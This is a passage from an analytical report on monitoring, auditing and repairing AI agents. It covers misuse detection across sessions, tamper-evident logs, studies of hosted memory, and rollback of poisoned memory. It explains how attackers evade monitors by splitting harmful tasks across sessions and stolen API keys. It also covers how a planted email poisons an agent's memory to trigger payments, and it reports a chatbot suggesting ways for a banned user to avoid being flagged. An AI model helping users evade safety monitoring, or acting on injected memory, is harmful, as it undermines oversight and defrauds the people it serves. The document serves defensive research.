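Other cases in that report were harder to detect because the attackers used stolen API keys, the codes a customer's software uses to log in to the model. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating them so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. Criminals linked to the data-theft group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks. In such cases the account belongs to an innocent company, and a monitor has to detect requests that don't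 fit that company's usual behaviour.

Both reports cover only campaigns that Anthropic found, and only the parts that ran on Claude, so they provide little evidence of how many campaigns escaped notice.

### The case for central records

Supporters of central monitoring can draw a general argument from these cases:

1. Some serious harm shows only across several interactions.
2. Linking those interactions requires stored records.
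3. The developer must be able to read the records.

If all three premises hold, a design that keeps such records away from the developer will let some serious harm go undetected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states the first two premises directly. It argues that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so a developer cannot check each interaction separately and discard the data immediately. The 2026 dispute over data retention centres on the third premise, which a later section tests against systems in which the customer holds the records.

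The first premise has good experimental support. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) studied decomposition attacks in biology and cybersecurity, in which an attacker splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and can use weaker models for part of the work. Splitting the task helped the attacker more than the best known jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering what it would normally refuse. *Magnet* (2026) spread such tasks over separate sessions and found that the method worked across subjects and model families, while checks on single sessions failed. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), the attacker opens as many accounts as needed and uses each one to request a single harmless-looking piece of a cyberattack.

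Researchers built these attacks themselves, so the results show that such attacks are possible but not how often they happen. The espionage campaign is better evidence that real attackers work this way. OpenAI has also found the pattern outside cybercrime. A user hints at an intention in one conversation, then makes a request in a later one that seems ordinary without the hint. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that when ChatGPT received notes on the earlier conversation, safe responses in difficult test cases improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. The premise is true of some harm but not all, because many dangerous requests are recognisable on their own.

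### What linking adds

Linking sessions can make a large difference to detection. Suppose that 1 account in 100,000 is a case of serious misuse, and that a certain kind of suspicious session is five times as common on those accounts as on others. Each such session multiplies the odds of misuse by 5, so the odds start at 1 to 99,999 and reach 5ⁿ to 99,999 after *n* linked sessions.

| Linked suspicious sessions | Odds of misuse | Probability of misuse |
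|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 99,999 | 0.005% |
| 2 | 25 to 99,999 | 0.025% |
| 4 | 625 to 99,999 | 0.6% |
| 6 | 15,625 to 99,999 | 13.5% |
| 8 | 390,625 to 99,999 | 80% |

With four linked sessions, reviewers would open about 160 innocent accounts for every guilty one. With eight linked sessions, they would open about one innocent account for every four guilty ones. If the attacker splits the eight sessions evenly between two accounts that nobody connects, the probability that each account is guilty stays at 0.6%.

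The multiplication assumes that sessions are independent, which means, for example, that one suspicious session from an innocent user does not make another more likely. Real sessions are seldom independent. A professional security tester asks about break-ins every working day. Suppose 1 account in 1,000 belongs to such a tester and produces the same suspicious sessions as a criminal's. There are then 100 innocent accounts that look the same for each misused one. Eight linked sessions give a probability of misuse of about 1% instead of 80%, and more sessions of the same kind cannot raise it. Reviewers would need different evidence, such as proof that the tester's client had agreed to the test.

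Milder dependence also greatly lowers the resulting probability. If the first session multiplies the odds by 5 and each later one by only 2, the probability after eight sessions is about 0.6%, roughly the same as after four independent ones.

In a decomposition attack, dependence between the questions can help the monitor. If each of eight questions is as common among innocent users as among attackers, scoring them separately leaves the odds that the user is an attacker unchanged. But very few innocent users would ask all eight, so the combination is evidence of an attack, which a monitor can find only by considering the questions together.

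### How much a developer has to store

To link sessions, the developer must keep something from each one, but it needn't be a full transcript. If each session adds evidence independently, the developer can keep one running score per account and discard the text. A score is useless if the evidence appears only when the sessions are read together, because the monitor then needs the text or a good summary of it.

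For rules that a single action can break, such as a limit on what an agent may access, the developer may not need to store anything. Chan and colleagues compare real-time monitoring to a filter that deletes a harmful chat message without keeping a log. By 2024, some cloud companies offered business customers terms without logging, provided that automatic abuse checks still ran.

OpenAI keeps notes on earlier conversations that contain more detail than a score but less than a transcript. A specially trained model writes these short, factual "safety summaries", which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. So far they cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, where the warning signs may be easier to summarise than the parts of a disguised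 cyberattack.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) proposes keeping a limited number of fragments from past sessions, those with the strongest signals, but an attacker can influence which ones are chosen. *Magnet* found that compressing a user's history along a single dimension works badly because irrelevant material can crowd out the signal. It recommends tracking what a user has gradually enabled the system to produce, instead of trying to infer the user's intentions.

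An agent's own memory may help the provider link sessions. If an attacker's agent loads a list of targets and stolen passwords at the start of a session, the provider can learn a good deal about earlier sessions from that one request. A careful attacker can avoid this by keeping the overall plan in separate software and sending the model only the part it needs, as the espionage group did in 2025.

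Detection also depends on how long records are kept. In the bookkeeper's case, a record of the March request kept for 30 days would be gone by June unless something had flagged it. Chan and colleagues note that delayed harms may require logs that outlast the agent, which is a much larger intrusion than storing records for a month.

The second premise is therefore true in a weaker form. The developer needs some lasting record, but it can often be much smaller than a full transcript. Even a good record does not guarantee detection. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* also tested a monitor that reasoned over many separate conversations. The monitor reduced misuse, but decomposition attacks could still often get past it.

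### Could outside services catch the harm instead?

Critics of central records can reply that a harmful act usually has a victim or passes through a service, and either can observe the act without reading anyone's private notes. Banks, for example, already suspend accounts when they suspect fraud. This kind of detection also works against an agent that runs on a local model, which no model provider can monitor.

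Outsiders often notice misuse late. The 2026 report describes an intrusion in which the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. The Russian group had agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected. Each victim also sees only the attack on itself, while the provider in the 2025 campaign could connect about 30 targets. Some dangerous work, such as planning an attack or designing a weapon, may involve no outside service until very late.

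Policy could give outside services more information about the agents that use them. Chan and colleagues made an early proposal for real-time monitoring, agent identifiers and activity logs. An agent identifier is a label on an agent's output, such as a line in its request to a bank, that shows that an AI agent is acting and possibly which one. It can come with an "agent card" that names the people responsible for the agent and lists the tools it can use. Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards, and can also record when the agent read or wrote its memory. Both the company running the agent and the services the agent uses would keep logs.

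The proposal also covers decentralised deployment, in which people download an agent and run it on rented or private hardware, or combine systems from several companies. Chan and colleagues expect some people to do this to avoid detection. They suggest that cloud companies could ask customers with very large deployments to prove that they have taken the proposed measures, but this would not cover one person running an agent on a laptop. They also suggest that banks and other services could refuse agents without an accepted identifier, which would affect agents wherever they run.

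An identifier would not have exposed the fraud on the bookkeeper, whose assistant was genuine and had permission to pay. But it could help a bank notice that many assistants started paying the same new account in the same week. An agent can avoid showing an identifier by using a website the way a person would. Chan and colleagues warn that the rule could push people towards approved companies that log far too much. They suggest voluntary standards, or requiring identifiers only for high-risk services, and do not call for immediate adoption. A year later, *Governing AI Agents* (2025) still described visibility into agents as limited.

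### Seeing is not acting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. The victims were the shooter's mother and brother, five students and an educator. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had flagged and banned the shooter's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier without telling the police.

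OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered banning it and referring it to the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that some safety staff had wanted to alert the police.

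OpenAI had access to the conversations, and its software flagged them and its staff read them. More data would not obviously have changed the outcome, because the decision depended on the threshold for telling the police. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account to the police today. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, and whether the law should require one is a separate question.

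OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public. Mark Follman, a journalist at Mother Jones, later reviewed large parts of the chat history and reported that the shooter told ChatGPT about the ban and that the chatbot suggested ways to avoid being flagged again. In September 2026, Vennavally-Rao reported that OpenAI had still not told Follman whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

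Both accounts were on OpenAI's own servers, but central storage did not ensure that the company would link them. Better linking might have brought the new account to reviewers' attention while the old one was still on file. The ban also had a drawback, since it ended the activity OpenAI knew about while the user continued on an account it had not linked to the first. Someone banned today could also switch to a downloaded model.

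## Audit from records on the user's device

When the real paper supplier tells the bookkeeper that it never sent the June invoice, the firm knows it has lost money but not how. To find out, an auditor has to reconstruct what the agent read, stored and did, connecting the payment to a line in MEMORY.md and that line to an email from March. Most of the evidence is on the bookkeeper's laptop, where no company can collect it and where somebody may have edited it.

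Researchers have studied this stage less than other stages. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classifies 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. These works focus more on storing and retrieving that information than on governing or repairing it.

### Four properties of a record

An auditor needs a record to have four properties, and it can have any of them without the others:

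- It is unaltered if nobody has changed it since the software wrote it.
- It is complete if it contains every event it should cover.
- It is truthful when written if each entry described the event correctly at the time.
- It is available if the auditor can obtain it and read it.

Cryptography helps mostly with detecting or preventing changes to a log. An unaltered log may still lack a payment because the software crashed before recording it, or contain an approval that the user never gave. Even a complete and accurate log is no use to the auditor if a thief has the laptop that holds it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it can protect only the events that reach it.

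How much a log's completeness matters depends on what the auditor wants to establish. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, considers a firm's claim that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. One genuine outside email sent without approval disproves the claim, even if half the log is missing. Confirming the claim requires evidence that the log covers every such email, and the agent's own log can't provide that.

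Zhao therefore checks the agent's log against records the agent does not write. In an invented example, the agent's log shows that a user confirmed an email in the chat window, and the firm's mail gateway shows that the email went out. The firm's policy requires approval from a separate permissions server, which has no approval on record for this email. If the server's log is complete, the email was sent without the required approval. An auditor with only the agent's log might have accepted the user's confirmation as approval.

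The bookkeeper's bank statement can replace the gateway as an outside check on payments. Memory is harder to check this way, because saving a line to MEMORY.md involves no outside service. The only outside trace may be the model provider's copy of the exchange, if it still has one. An auditor could instead replay every logged write and compare the result with the current file. A line that no logged write explains would mean the log is incomplete or somebody edited the file by hand. But this check would miss a note that someone added and removed without logging either change.

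### A four-entry log

The standard protection against alteration is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and finding two texts with the same one is practically impossible. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint. With H for the hash function and F₀ for a fixed starting value, a log of the invoice fraud might look like this:

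| Entry | Event | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March: read an email from "the paper supplier" | F₁ = H(F₀, entry 1) |
| 2 | 3 March: saved a note that the supplier's invoices are pre-approved | F₂ = H(F₁, entry 2) |
| 3 | 9 June: opened an invoice in the supplier's name | F₃ = H(F₂, entry 3) |
| 4 | 9 June: paid the invoice | F₄ = H(F₃, entry 4) |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "saved the supplier's phone number". An auditor who recomputes the chain gets a value different from the stored F₂ and detects the change. If the tamperer also replaces F₂, F₃ no longer matches. But the hash function is public, so a tamperer who can write to the whole file can quickly recompute F₂, F₃ and F₄ and make the chain valid again. A chain by itself therefore detects only accidental changes and edits that leave some of the affected hashes un-updated.

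Deleting entries from the end is even easier. If someone deletes entry 4, the first three still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes such a log in a biosecurity screening tool, points out that a shortened log is indistinguishable from one that was always short. The remedy for both problems is to deposit the latest fingerprint and the number of entries somewhere the tamperer cannot reach. An auditor who gets F₄ and the number 4 from there will notice a missing payment or a rewritten note.

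The laptop also has to deposit each fingerprint before anyone alters the entries it covers. If it deposits F₂ in March, nobody can rewrite the March entries in June without creating a mismatch with F₂. If it deposits a fingerprint once a week, up to a week of entries can be rewritten without detection.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect the entries made between deposits. Schneier and Kelsey had set out the method earlier in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The logging machine starts with a secret key shared with a second, trusted machine. For each entry, it uses the current key to compute a check code, then replaces that key with its hash and destroys the old one. An intruder who takes over the logging machine in June finds only the current key and cannot use it to recover the keys from March.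 The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can derive all the others and check every code.

Schneier and Kelsey describe two limits of this scheme. Cryptography can reveal that someone has deleted entries but cannot prevent the deletion. Nothing protects entries written after an attacker takes control, because the machine then records whatever the attacker wants. If an intruder had controlled the logging software in March, entry 2 could have been false from the start, and every fingerprint would still have been correct.

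For the bookkeeper, the second limit may not matter much. The March email fooled the model but didn't give the attacker control of the laptop, so the logging software would probably have recorded the false note accurately. This assumes that an ordinary program writes the log and that the agent's tools cannot reach the file. An owner who misuses an agent is much harder to audit, because they can copy the first key before the software destroys it, or install a version that never logs the incriminating entries. Unless sealed hardware runs the logging software, a log on the owner's device is reliable only if the owner was honest when it was written.

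### Shorter proofs, and what a fingerprint can leak

Checking one event in a hash chain means processing everything between that event and the latest fingerprint. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log that arranges the fingerprints in a tree instead. The software hashes the events in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one fingerprint at the top covers the whole log. To prove that an event belongs to the log, it supplies only the neighbouring fingerprints on the path to the top. In a log of 80 million events, a proof for one event takes about 3 kilobytes, compared with about 800 megabytes for a hash chain.

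One person's assistant is very unlikely to produce 80 million events, so the saving in size may not matter. A tree might still help with privacy, because the bookkeeper could show a bank the March entry and prove that it belongs to the log without handing over entries about anything else.

Other systems limit what an auditor reads in different ways. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of each entry and lets the operator disclose events one at a time. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), which controls what agents may do, the chain covers fingerprints of the contents rather than the encrypted contents themselves, so an auditor can still verify the chain after the software permanently erases old contents.

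The deposited fingerprint also reveals to its recipient when the agent was active and, from the entry count, roughly how much it did. A depository may be able to test guesses about an entry's contents. Suppose it holds F₃ and F₄ and suspects that entry 4 records a payment to a certain supplier. It can hash F₃ with a version of the entry for each plausible amount until one gives F₄. Adding a long random string to every entry, and keeping the string on the laptop, prevents this.

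It matters who holds the deposits. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log an organisation runs for itself may show tampering, but outsiders still have to trust that organisation. Somebody also has to check the deposits. Crosby and Wallach warn that a dishonest logger can give different auditors different versions of its history, and the auditors will discover this only if they compare the fingerprints they received.

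### What an investigator finds on a laptop today

Even without this cryptography, a local agent can leave a lot of evidence. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine and saved a copy of the disk after each action. They compared successive copies to find which files each action had changed. Almost everything was in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. Besides the memory files, it held old versions of the settings, files the user had sent, and the definitions and run logs of scheduled tasks.

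The richest source was the session transcripts, which contain the conversation, the model's reasoning traces and every tool call. In the bookkeeper's case, the March transcript should therefore include the email the agent read and then the call that wrote the false note. This would show where the note came from, which MEMORY.md does not record. But the transcripts are ordinary files in the owner's folder, so they may have been altered or deleted by June.

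An auditor also can't settle the matter by giving the agent the March email again. Gruber and Hilgert warn that identical inputs may not leave identical traces, because the model's choices vary from run to run. If the agent ignores the email the second time, that doesn't prove it did so in March.

### What hosted memory shows its own user

Central storage probably makes auditing easier for the company's own investigators, since a company's server is harder to tamper with than a laptop, but it may leave the user worse off.

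*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu et al., 2026) examined 2,050 entries from ChatGPT's memory. Eighty volunteers had used their legal right of access to obtain their data from OpenAI, and 65 of them had memory entries. Only 84 entries (4%) followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory". ChatGPT created the other 96% without a detectable explicit request. A keyword search may miss some indirect requests, but a larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), found a similar share after allowing for misspellings and several languages. It analysed data from 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and classed over 95% of entries as unrequested.

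People who never asked for an entry are unlikely to know it exists, let alone where it came from. The entries can also be personal. In the study of 2,050 entries, 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained something about the user's mental life, most often a wish or a goal.

Dash, Wu and colleagues also tried to trace the entries to their sources. By their measure, an entry's word overlap averaged 47% with the message that triggered it and 84% with the user's whole history, including earlier memories. The second figure slightly overstates the match, since a long history will contain most common words anyway. In a stricter test, a language model judged that users had stated or closely paraphrased the content of 77% of entries, that 14% were reasonable inferences, and that 9% had weak support or none. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved "User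 likes Nirvana." An auditor who has only the memory entry cannot tell whether the user said this or ChatGPT inferred it.

These studies relied on data that OpenAI handed over. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested whether companies show users everything their agents store about them. In June and July 2026 they audited the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They invented two people with about 83 personal details each, from blood type to immigration status, and chose unusual values that an agent was unlikely to guess. Automated browsers then chatted with the agents as these people, mentioning the details while asking for ordinary help and never asking the agent to remember anything.

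The researchers next deleted the chat history but kept the saved memory. They looked for the details on the memory page that each company shows its users, then asked the agent about each one. The table gives the percentage of details they found.

| Agent | On the memory page | By asking about each detail |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8 | 71.1 |
| Gemini | 0 | 30.1 |
| Copilot | 0 | 34.9 |
| Claude | 25.3 | 25.3 |
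| Replika | 38.6 | 48.2 |

On average, the memory pages showed about 21% of the details and the questions recovered about 42%, so users could see roughly half of what the agents could recall. The two figures were equal for Claude, which suggests that the gap is avoidable.

Questions are an imperfect method too. In one case, Copilot denied having the user's birth date, then revealed it when asked in different words. More information may therefore be stored than the table shows.

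The researchers then deleted the saved memory as well and waited 48 hours. ChatGPT still revealed the detail in 26.7% of its answers to the direct questions, compared with 35.0% before, and Copilot in 23.8%, compared with 24.8%. Gemini and Claude revealed almost nothing. Some of the "hidden" details in the table may therefore have come from chats that the companies had not fully deleted rather than from a hidden memory store, and the user can see neither source.

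The same audit tested how easily unwanted material gets into memory. When the invented users pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this", Copilot stored 65.1% of the details, up from 39.8%, counting details found by any method. In a separate test with an email tool, Gemini sent 59 of the 83 details to an outside recipient at least once.

Jarin and colleagues used two invented people and free accounts, which is a narrow basis for exact rates, and they could not inspect the companies' servers. Ordinary users can't inspect them either. A bookkeeper with a hosted assistant might find no trace of the false note on the memory page, while one with OpenClaw can open the file and read it.

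### Who might audit, and what each would need

The owner needs to see more of the records' content than any other auditor, but needs the least proof that the records are genuine. An owner whose agent has paid a fraudster wants readable records that go back before the first bad entry, and help searching them. Gruber and Hilgert have released a free tool that extracts and links OpenClaw's records. Fingerprints become useful when the owner has to convince someone else that the records are genuine, such as a bank that suspects the bookkeeper of making up the hijacking.

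An employer usually wants to know who authorised an action as well as what happened. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) lists the records a business would need, including prompts, identities, memory reads and writes, tool calls and approvals. An employer that administers the laptop can copy each entry to its own server immediately. Schneier and Kelsey note that a constant, reliable connection to the trusted machine makes their scheme unnecessary, because that machine already has the log. But the employer then holds whatever its staff told the assistant, so they lose much of the privacy that local storage offered.

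A developer investigating a hijacked agent probably needs only the software version, the malicious text and the steps by which that text entered memory. To learn how many other laptops contain the same text, the developer has to ask their owners.

A regulator is more likely to test a general claim, for example that an agent always asks before paying. European law will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, but Zhao observes that the rule does not specify which records would settle a given claim. Zhao proposes fixing four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the exact policy, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. For a local agent, the regulator would also need logs from a fair sample of owners, because owners with something to hide may not volunteer theirs.

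Fingerprints deposited elsewhere are most useful to a court, which may have to rely on a device owned by the accused. If the laptop's log ends at entry 2 and the depository has a count of 4, the court knows that two entries are missing, but not what they contained or whether they were deleted or lost when a disk failed. Even a full log may not settle who was responsible. A confirmation shows that somebody using the bookkeeper's account approved the payment, but not whether that person had read the invoice.

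## Undoing changes to memory the developer does not hold

Once the bookkeeper has traced the June payment to the false note from March, the firm needs to restore the assistant's memory to a state it can trust. Rollback means returning memory to an earlier good state, or removing a bad entry and everything derived from it. Deleting only the false note isn't enough, because the assistant may have written other notes based on it. Patching the software may keep the next malicious email out of memory, but it doesn't remove the March note. Cancelling the assistant's login at the bank stops the payments only until the assistant gets a new login.

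Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the systems they surveyed. Most of those systems don't record which of an agent's decisions relied on a given memory entry, so nobody can tell afterwards what needs repair.

### The invoice fraud in 400 entries

Suppose the assistant's memory holds 400 entries, numbered in the order it wrote them, when the fraud is discovered. Entry 212 is the planted note that the paper supplier's invoices are pre-approved. Some weeks later, the assistant summarized a batch of notes about suppliers in entry 260 and included the false claim. From that summary it derived entry 301, a rule to pay regular suppliers without asking.

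Restoring a snapshot taken just before entry 212 removes all three, but it also removes 186 later entries that had nothing to do with the fraud. Real snapshots are seldom so well timed. If the last clean one ended at entry 190, the firm would lose 207 unrelated entries.

Selective removal takes out only entries 212, 260 and 301. The assistant can then rewrite the summary from the legitimate notes that went into it. This works only if the software recorded provenance, meaning where each entry came from and which later entries derive from it. Without provenance, the bookkeeper could search for the supplier's name and find entry 212, but would miss entry 301, which doesn't mention the supplier.

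Neither method brings the money back. The bookkeeper has to ask the bank to recall the payment, and the recall may fail. *MemTX* (2026), a design for agent memory, quarantines summaries until the software can rebuild them from surviving sources, compensates for reversible actions, and logs the others as effects that have leaked out. It decides in advance which tools are reversible, so it can't handle a refund that was reversible when the agent made it but has since settled.

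A real memory also has more places to clean than the one in this example. According to *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), a fact can start in a conversation and end up in a summary, a search index, a linked document and a user profile. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds skills, permissions, cached plans and files shared with others to the list of things a rollback should cover.

### Checkpoints

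Snapshots are the easier method to build because they need no provenance. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for agents like OpenClaw. The software would periodically save a checkpoint of memory that had passed validation, with a tree of fingerprints for verifying it later. If the software detected an anomaly, it would restore the last good checkpoint. The paper demonstrates several attacks on OpenClaw, including memory poisoning, but reports no test of checkpoint recovery.

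The invoice fraud would be a hard test because the proposed validation checks for contradictions, policy violations and hidden instructions, and entry 212 reads like an ordinary office rule. If it passed in March, every checkpoint from then until June would contain it. The fingerprints wouldn't help, since nobody had altered those checkpoints. Somebody would still have to work out when the problem began and accept losing everything recorded after that point.

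### How well selective repair works

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how six ordinary memory systems respond when a source entry turns out to be wrong and is deleted, corrected or replaced. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries remained available to the agent. The paper's own design withdraws everything derived from the bad source before starting any repair, then returns an entry to use only after rebuilding and checking it. If provenance is complete, this design guarantees that no affected entry remains available. But on one set of tool-use tasks, it could return only 22.4% of the repairable derived entries after a deletion, and 45.1% after a correction.

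In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared several repair methods on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. Each method received a list of the faulty memory entries and had to produce a correct answer to the request that had gone wrong. The researchers then repeated the request with the repaired memory to see whether the failure came back.

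| Repair | Correct answer after repair | Failure came back (of repaired cases) | Good memories kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% |
| Delete the entries the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% |
| Let a model judge what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% |
| Follow recorded dependencies and rerun the affected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% |
| Follow recorded dependencies and rerun nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% |

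Following the dependencies gave the most correct answers, but a quarter of those repairs didn't last. Rerunning nearly every step produced much more durable repairs but took about four times as many model calls. For an assistant that pays invoices, the extra calls are probably worth it.

The experiment is weaker evidence about entries like 260 and 301 than it looks in the table. Of 143 derived memories that were candidates for removal, the method kept 141 because they had some other support, and it quarantined none. The test for support was lenient, since one unaffected source was enough to keep an entry. Suppose entry 301 was derived from both the poisoned summary and a genuine note that the supplier delivers every month. The method would keep the rule because of the note, even though monthly deliveries don't justify paying without asking.

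Chae, Luo and colleagues criticise this leniency in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), but they also found that removing every derived entry is wasteful. In their simulations, an assistant received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and drew chains of yes-or-no conclusions from them before the researchers corrected the errors. Only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were wrong afterwards. For example, if a delivery needs approval from either the owner or the manager, and both have approved it, the delivery still has the approval it needs when one of the two turns out to be false.

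A laptop may need to keep only a fairly small record of provenance, provided that it covers the entries that materially supported each conclusion. When a model recorded only those entries, its records led to about half of the dependent entries in the longest chains, but to 95% to 100% of the wrong ones. Random records with the same number of links led to only about two-thirds of the wrong entries. The selective records worked because they nearly always included enough facts to settle the conclusion on their own, so the conclusion stands as long as none of those facts changes. However, nobody in these simulations was trying to hide a dependency. An attacker might word a note so that the model uses it without listing it as support.

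### Asking the agent to clean up

Few owners have any of these research systems, so the obvious step for the bookkeeper is to ask the assistant to fix its own memory. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemSecBench* with 310 cases on OpenClaw and Hermes, using several models and memory systems. After poisoning the memory, they gave the agent a neutral request to repair it that did not identify the bad entry.

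On average, the agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases. They kept all the memories they should have kept in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. With OpenClaw's own memory files, the rate for doing both ranged from 46.3% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 87.5% with GPT-5.5. With Hermes's own memory, GPT-5.5 did both in 51.2%. An owner who has an agent clean up its memory should copy the memory folder first.

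Naming the entry to remove does not solve the problem. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie et al., November 2026) is a set of tests for agent memory that covers correction and deletion. Each of its 100 scenarios builds a chain of related facts over several sessions. The user then changes one fact and asks the agent to forget another. The researchers asked the same questions before and after, and counted a success only if the agent had known the answer beforehand, so a system got no credit for forgetting something it had never stored.

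The best system, the researchers' own MilaMem, carried out 47% of the deletions. Letta carried out 19%, and the other three systems carried out none. No system scored above 3.7% on corrections. To pass, the agent had to give the new answer for facts that depended on the changed one, just as correcting entry 212 requires updating entry 301.

Some of the zeros result from how the researchers connected the systems. Mem0, for example, can delete a record by its identifier, but the test didn't give the agent that function. MilaMem's successes are also weaker than they look, because it hides deleted memories from searches but keeps the originals in a raw log.

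*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. A system had to remove the information it was asked to forget, keep the rest, remain able to learn similar facts and resist attempts to extract what it had deleted. No memory system in the study met all four requirements on more than 1.5% of 135 requests. One cause is that some systems store the same fact as a raw message, an extracted fact and a compressed note, so deleting one copy leaves the others.

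### Filtering what the agent recalls

A bad entry does no harm if the agent never receives it. Goel and colleagues also tested two filters against memory poisoning, both using a language model to spot suspicious entries. A retention policy screens each entry before storage, and a recall policy screens entries at retrieval. The researchers ran 360 attacks from the earlier study by Dash and colleagues against MilaMem, inserting the malicious entries directly instead of tricking an agent into writing them.

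| Policy | Answers that followed the poisoned memory |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| Retention only | 15.0% |
| Recall only | 17.8% |
| Both | 11.4% |

The recall policy matters more for undoing an attack, since it can catch an entry that has been in memory for months. An agent maker could ship a recall policy to every laptop without knowing about entry 212 or reading anybody's notes. But the entry would remain on disk, and the policy might fail to catch it later.

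Goel and colleagues did not measure how much these anti-poisoning policies reduced helpfulness. The nearest evidence comes from a separate privacy test, in which a different recall policy withheld sensitive details unless the task clearly needed them. The share of tasks with a privacy leak fell from 57.6% to 31.8%, and the share of helpful answers fell from 74.9% to 70.1%. In another test, retention policies that banned one category of information also made MilaMem lose about 16% of the facts it was allowed to keep. A filter for malicious business rules would presumably also block some genuine ones.

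### Devices that bring the entry back

Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant also runs on a phone and an office computer, with encrypted sync across all three devices. In March, the sync service copies entry 212 to each of them because it can't distinguish false notes from true ones.

Removing the entry is harder than spreading it. If the laptop deletes entry 212, the sync software may find it on the phone, treat it as new and copy it back. The usual remedy is a deletion marker, a small record that makes the other devices delete their copies too. Markers take up space, so some systems discard them after a while. The database Cassandra keeps them for ten days by default, and a machine disconnected for longer can bring deleted data back. A phone left in a drawer over the summer could likewise restore the bookkeeper's deleted entry.

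The phone may also have written its own entries while offline. If its copy of the assistant summarized some notes in May, the phone may hold another summary with the false claim, which the repair on the laptop did not cover. The repair therefore has to run again whenever a device reconnects, using that device's provenance.

Restoring a snapshot has the same problem on a larger scale. The restored laptop has 211 entries while the phone has 400, and an ordinary merge would return all 189 missing entries, including the planted one. To prevent this, the owner can pause syncing and give the restored memory a new version number. The other devices must then replace their copies before they sync again. A sync server that can see the version number could enforce this rule without reading the notes. Backups need the same care, since restoring an old one can also bring the planted entry back.

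### What a developer can do from outside

A company that hosts the memory can search every account for the planted sentence, suspend the matches, and correct any mistakes later from backups. It can also restore all accounts to an earlier date at once, but customers who never received the malicious email would lose months of notes. The company would still need provenance, because a search for the sentence in entry 212 would miss the rule in entry 301. Hosting also doesn't guarantee that deletion works. In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, ChatGPT revealed details that its user had deleted.

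With local memory, several parties can help, but each has only part of the remedy.

| Step | Who can take it | What it achieves | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a warning | Anyone who knows of the attack | Tells owners what to look for | Every bad entry, until its owner acts |
| Ship a signed update | Agent maker | Searches each device and sets matches aside | Devices without the update, and entries the search misses |
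| Refuse service | Model provider | Stops its model from acting on the false note | The note itself, which another model may follow |
| Revoke access | Bank, email service or other issuer of a login | Stops the agent's actions at that service | The note itself, and the agent's access elsewhere |

The signed update comes closest to what a hosting company can do. A digital signature lets the laptop check that the update came from the agent maker. The update can then search memory locally, follow any recorded provenance and show the owner the proposed deletions, without the notes having to leave the device. This works best when all the laptops store memory in the same way. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes how much today's memory systems differ. Cognee, for example, doesn't expose record identifiers through its public interface, so outside software can't delete individual records.

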